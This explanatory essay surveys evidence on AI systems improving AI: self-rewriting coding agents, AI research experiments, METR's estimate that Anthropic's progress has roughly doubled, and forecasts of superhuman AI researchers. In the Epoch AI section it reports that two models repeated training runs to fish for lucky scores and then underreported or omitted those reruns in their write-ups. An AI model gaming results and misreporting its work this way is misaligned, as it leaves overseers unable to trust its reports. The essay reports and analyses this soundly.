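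Changing the scale doesn't always remove an infinity. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, which was the problem with Chalmers's proportionality thesis. But if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too. How much the measure covers matters more than its scale. Skill in one field could grow without limit, on a suitable scale, while a score covering many fields stayed finite.

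Ord replies that efficiency models give something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Solomonoff had a reason to expect that this would help. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share their ideas in full detail, while separate scientists have to put theirs into words. But even if the lower bound holds, it applies to the amount of research and doesn't set a minimum level of intelligence. Ord acknowledges that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

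Self-improvement could therefore lead to superintelligence, but it might not. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people do, and there is no obvious reason why human level should be the limit for most other abilities. Progress could still stall with AI that is superhuman at programming and mathematics but ordinary at work where feedback is slow or hard to score. The stall might be temporary, because a very large automated workforce could look for alternatives to neural networks or design better chips. If hardware was the constraint, progress might resume a few years later with the next generation of chips.

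## What happens when AI systems are set to improve AI?

Growth models lump all AI research together. Researchers can also study the feedback loop directly. They can let a program rewrite its own code and check whether the new version is better at making the next change, or they can give AI a research problem and compare its work with people's.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

The theoretical ancestor of these programs is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well it is doing. One part of the program, the proof searcher, looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it would be useful, and the machine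 switches when it finds such a pair. The new code can replace even the proof searcher. Each rewrite is also the best one available as measured by the utility function, because the proof has to establish that it isn't worth searching on for a better one.

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because the proofs it requires are too hard to produce. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to an AI agent that writes code. A testing tool designed for one setup can confuse an agent that works in another, even though an extra tool seems bound to help. Proving that the tool helps would require predicting how a network with billions of weights will react to it.

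The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It begins with a single, simple coding agent: the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
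3. The new version attempts a set of programming problems. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane changes. The agent began viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best one.

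The underlying model's weights and the procedure for running the archive stayed fixed. To test whether the gains compounded, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The improved agents were therefore better at making further improvements, as recursion requires. They sustained progress but did not make it explosive, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. A single run took about two weeks. The best agent roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent but fell short of the best commercial ones.

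Part of the gain may be luck. The winner scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems the system used to compare agents, but 30.7% on the full test. The top scorer among dozens of noisy results tends to be one that got lucky. Most of the SWE-bench gain seems real, though, because it carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had never used. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

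The design also assumes that an agent that is better at programming is better at improving itself, but Liu and colleagues warn that this isn't necessarily true. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. Another successor, Hyperagents, also lets the system edit the procedure that modifies it, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

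AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves other programs rather than its own code. The user normally supplies an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve on the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also proposed a circuit change that Google included in the design of an upcoming AI chip.

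Here a model has helped to train its own successors, but the feedback loop is weak. Speeding up one operation by 23% cut total training time by only 1%, so that operation must have taken about a twentieth of the training time, and making it instantaneous would save only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%. The model that proposed the changes and the evaluator both stayed fixed during the search. For the gains to compound, cheaper training would have to produce a Gemini that was better at finding the next saving, and a 1% saving is too small for us to tell whether that happens.

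### Giving AI a research problem

In these systems, people chose what to improve and how to score it. In three studies from the second half of 2026, AI did more of the work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that tested whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

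Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the extra time, the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. A self-improvement loop that relied on such reports would keep changes that do nothing.

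A lack of ideas was not the only problem, since even a model that was given the SDPO paper did not match the original result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably come across SDPO in training, but they also fell short. Astra scored highest, using a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

The experiment covers only one invention, SDPO, and the standard is high because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Owen and Bye don't say how many human researchers would have matched it with the same budget.

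*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that Salvaggio cites, which used a more open task. The researchers took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. The people who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

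Using the original authors as judges avoids a weakness of ordinary peer review. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Yet the agents had done all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent worked out why its rented machines kept crashing and fixed the fault. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

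The agents fell short because of poor judgement. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, dropped it, and moved on to something weaker. They used less than half of their model budget. Both had access to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

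Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding produced nearly all the same failures, so the model or scaffolding probably doesn't explain them. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's experiment, these agents didn't hide or misrepresent their data.

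### Where AI beats the experts

AI did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests a narrower skill. It measures how well a model picks its next experiment and learns from the last one, which the paper calls experimental taste. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and this repeats until 40 hours on one chip are used up. Every model gets the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives no advantage.

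The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per task, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to get equally good results. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

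Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 90 points in ten hours and 100 points in forty. A model whose score is always a ninth higher than the expert's reaches 100 in ten hours, so it is four times as efficient even though its results are only 11% better.

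Efficiency itself matters for the feedback loop because, if the stock of chips is fixed and experiments are the bottleneck, doubling what researchers get out of each experiment is like doubling the chips available for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking can replace experiments, which bears on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 reason at length between experiments, its efficiency rose 1.38-fold and its cost rose 53%. That would suggest some room for substitution, but the confidence interval for the efficiency multiplier runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

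Researchers measured how fast AI skill grew on eight small tasks. When they put this trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that skill grows as fast in frontier research as it does on those tasks.

None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component new to the research literature. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, which weakens the evidence that AI can't invent methods. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods and 20% tuned one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough time to benefit from inventing a new method.

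A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a longer record. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* classifies Muon, a training algorithm people devised in 2024, as a deep optimisation rather than a shallow one. Muon cut the training time by 21%. AI systems have contributed to a few of the contest's more recent improvements. Separately, an AI system made one operation in AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the problem thought the AI used a strategy similar to the best human ones but executed it better.

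### How long a task can AI complete?

METR covers a wider range of work with its time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

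If that continued for roughly ten months, models would be able to do a month of skilled work, about 170 hours. The trend is faster than the one Tadepalli used to estimate whether AI was automating research tasks fast enough for an explosion. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and his other figures unchanged, capability returns would rise from about 3.5 to 4.1. That wouldn't change his conclusion much, since he found that efficiency returns were probably the tighter limit.

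METR also gave models some tasks that need judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Why the results differ

The table puts four of the experiments in order of how much people did for the AI in advance.

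| Experiment | What people supplied | Feedback during the work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and a scoring program | An automatic score for every attempt | 1% off Gemini's training time |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The problem, the data and a scoring program | A reliable score, usually within ten minutes | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Owen and Bye | A goal and a method to beat | Noisy results from long training runs | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
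| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Reviews by other AIs | Two rejections |

AI did much better in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests than in those of Kirgis and colleagues, but both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the difference. On *TasteVal*'s tasks, the model was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human attempts, a gap that was not statistically significant. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it six days and a research question, it wrote papers that experts rejected outright.

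Clear scoring explains some of the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the score and the scoring method from the model. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts who set the baseline also had the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models.

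Models seem particularly bad at telling real improvements from luck. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness is hard to see when scores are reliable, but it showed in Epoch AI's experiment, where results were noisy.

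Scoring also affects training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have been slower elsewhere.

Task length also matters, but less directly. The human authors had spent months on the questions that Kirgis and colleagues used, far longer than any time horizon METR has measured. If a project had ten stages in a row and a model had an even chance of getting through each, it would finish about one project in a thousand, unless it could notice its mistakes and go back. The agents were bad at going back, but they didn't run out of time. They committed themselves within hours and finished with money left over, so a longer deadline alone would probably not have been enough.

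None of the three studies tested whether AI can choose a good research question, because people chose the question, or at least the goal, each time. Anthropic has tested something closer to this with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

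Newer models still fall short in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two in the title, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The gap may narrow if developers find a way to score research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning and train models in judgement as they now train them in programming. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. In the meantime,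 people can supply the judgement and leave the engineering to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this help speeds up a company's research.

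## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is one of several attempts to measure how much AI helps the companies that build it. The published figures describe four different things:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes
- how much more work each researcher gets done
- how fast the company's models improve

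Each of these can rise a lot while the next one on the list hardly moves. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code. People then write only a fifth of it, so it's tempting to conclude that research goes five times as fast. But consider a researcher whose typical project used to take 40 hours:

| Part of the project | Without AI | When AI writes 80% of the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 10 hours | 2 hours |
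| Checking AI's code | – | 2 hours |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Waiting for experiments to finish | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 34 hours |

The researcher is now about 18% faster. If AI wrote all the code instantly and without mistakes, the project would still take 30 hours. Research would go five times as fast only if it consisted entirely of writing code and nobody had to check what AI wrote.

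The share of code that AI writes can also understate how much it helps. An agent can save time on work other than coding, such as interpreting results, and when code takes less effort to write, it becomes worth running experiments that researchers would previously have skipped.

### What the companies report

Anthropic says its staff copied short snippets of code from early chatbots, while the agents of 2025 and 2026 could write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person has grown eightfold. But the amount of code is a poor measure of its value, since people ask for more code when it takes almost no effort to write.

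Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a more direct measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development, but the effect on the company's progress depends on which tasks AI completes. If people still do the work that limits the pace, automating the rest speeds up progress very little.

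In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied by type of task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The 46% average therefore includes both work that OpenAI can nearly hand over and work where its agents usually fail.

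OpenAI's researchers are using much more AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. By October it was $2,400 at list prices. The chart measures AI use rather than research output.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

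The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, since the speed-up may have come after October, or AI may be keeping progress on its old trend as new ideas get harder to find. But an index is better evidence about the pace of progress than a remark in an interview.

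Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

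### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

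The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates that the rise became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

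When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. The index is also less informative at the top of its range, because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests.

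METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

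Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which are needed for the growth models. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, especially on how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

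There are some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that gives any evaluator in its position a reason to be lenient.

### Was it AI, or a new way of training?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's ongoing comment thread, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's scores showed no similar speedup until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one such speedup, and Anthropic may simply have benefited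 from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models gives this some support. METR also partly agrees, since it allows for other causes in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, and the public scores fit either explanation. More data would help show which is right. If the cause is a new training method, the index should keep rising at about its current rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if the cause is AI, the index should rise faster and faster as the models get better at research.

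The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models that METR included make this reading hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits METR's chart quite well. With so few models, one large jump is easily mistaken for part of a steeper trend.

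### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up research work by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that speedup. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from training compute and better software. Suppose each used to supply half of it. Compute is still growing at its old pace, so software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software research depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, research output is the square root of their product, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in these assumptions and gets a range of four to nine times as much labour. She then raises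 her guess to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster.

A tenfold gain is like giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes. That would help more than hiring nine more people per researcher, because large teams waste effort on coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports are weak evidence, since the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

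The estimate also depends heavily on σ. At a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so it could never triple the pace of software progress. If METR is right about AI's role, extra labour must therefore be a better substitute for experiments than a σ of 0.5 implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the doubling rules out the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute, because Anthropic's compute has not been growing any faster than before. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that view. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will hold research back later, when there is even more labour per chip.

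### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic uses the factor of two as a warning threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

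The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "not yet" conveyed more confidence than the evidence allowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

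In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic can therefore accept that the threshold applies without accepting METR's estimate that progress has already doubled. Cotra thinks Anthropic has also met the threshold based on the observed pace.

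### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic was still adding chips and staff throughout the period, so a doubled pace does not show that progress would keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated their threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for the case where such outside inputs stop growing.

There is a threshold because each gain gives researchers better AI but also makes the next gain harder. In the simplest reading, each point takes 15% more research than the last. If each point also makes research 15% more productive, every point takes as long as the one before. If it adds only 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, each point takes about 5% longer than the last, and progress slows. This is the same balance that r describes, measured in index points instead of doublings of efficiency.

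We can roughly compare METR's findings with this threshold by using Cotra's figure. If AI had made researchers ten times as productive over the 29 points that Anthropic gained in a year, each point would have raised productivity by about 8%. With the twelvefold gain that staff report, each point would have raised it by about 9%, which matches their estimate but is well short of 15%. But if nearly all of a tenfold gain came in the latest 15 points, each of those raised productivity by about 17%, which is above the threshold. The calculation assumes that a point on Anthropic's version of the index is worth the same as a point on the original. We can't tell from present data whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

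Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists who worked on the threshold call their numbers a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they ask AI companies to release more data on it. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

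Davidson reaches a similarly mixed view by dividing the loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's report shows the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the other two somewhat stronger. He argues that people who doubt AI caused the speed-up should also revise their views, because ordinary research effort must then be producing more progress than they thought. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but still thinks what follows "could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

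*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for a stronger feedback loop. However, METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted, and problems such as new ideas running out could take longer than a year to appear.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

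Many AI researchers took the possibility seriously well before METR's report. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

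Seventeen also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models to themselves. One reason was that selling such a model would speed up rivals' research too. Another was that chips serving customers can't be used for research. Others thought companies would need the revenue too much to hold a model back. If companies keep such models private, outside measurements based on public models will lag behind actual progress, as the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models already suggest.

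The interviews are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some participants through papers on self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so people who thought the subject was nonsense were less likely to be included.

Forecasts have changed quickly since then. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during that year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development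 substantially. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The forecast changed mainly because of METR's estimate, which implies that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast therefore isn't independent evidence of a speed-up. If Anthropic's progress doubled mostly because of a new training method, or if the true figure is nearer 1.3, much of the reason for the shorter timeline disappears. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

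The group's record is also a reason for some caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Other forecasters have guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply.

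## How many instances could run at once, and what do numbers add?

Once AI can do a researcher's work, a company's chips will determine how many researchers it has. To estimate the number, we need a unit of AI output. The usual one is the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The calculation is then:

workers = (chips × tokens per chip per day) / tokens for one person's day of work

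*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with its model GPT-5. By its estimate, OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which was about 44% of the company's total. Allowing for the fact that chips run well below full speed in practice, these could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion calculations per token.

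They also estimated the figure from ChatGPT usage, which was about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for other software that uses GPT-5, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion.

The number of tokens that equals a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million. The table compares these conversions with an older method, which divides the available computing power by a guess at the human brain's, and with an estimate by Chan and colleagues for AI researchers.

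| Estimate | Daily capacity | One worker's day | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, by speed of thought | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, by finished tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Brain comparison | 10²⁵ calculations | About 10²⁰ calculations | 100,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000–5 million tokens | 2–200 million |

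Epoch AI combines its two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about 700 times the staff of all the leading AI companies, but a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

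Chan and colleagues conclude that if AI reached expert level at AI research, one developer's present chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. They use the same method and the same company as Epoch AI, so their estimate isn't independent support for Epoch AI's figure. They also assume that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If it had to reason for much longer and used 100 million tokens to do a researcher's daily work, 10 trillion tokens would cover a day's work for only 100,000 researchers. Even then, that is far more than the thousands that leading companies employ.

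An instance can work all night and may think faster or slower than a person, so a count of worker-equivalents is not a count of instances. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each instance wrote 50 tokens a second, about 4.4 million would be running at any moment.

### More workers from the same chips

These figures go out of date quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If OpenAI has kept pace, its capacity has roughly quadrupled since Epoch AI's estimate.

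More efficient software lets the same chips run more instances. Chan and colleagues note that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If efficiency improved that fast, the same chips could run 100 times as many instances after about two years at the 9-fold rate, or eight months at the 900-fold rate. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so software alone would take longer.

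The price declines are also for a fixed level of ability. If a developer uses the savings to make each instance more capable, the number running may hardly rise, even as last year's level of ability becomes very cheap.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes three ways he says a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take.

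A large population of AIs is a collective superintelligence only if the group as a whole vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many very general fields, according to the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. Bostrom thought the three forms of superintelligence would be good at different things at first, but that any of them could eventually create the other two. A population of human-level AIs could therefore matter a great deal if it invented something more intelligent.

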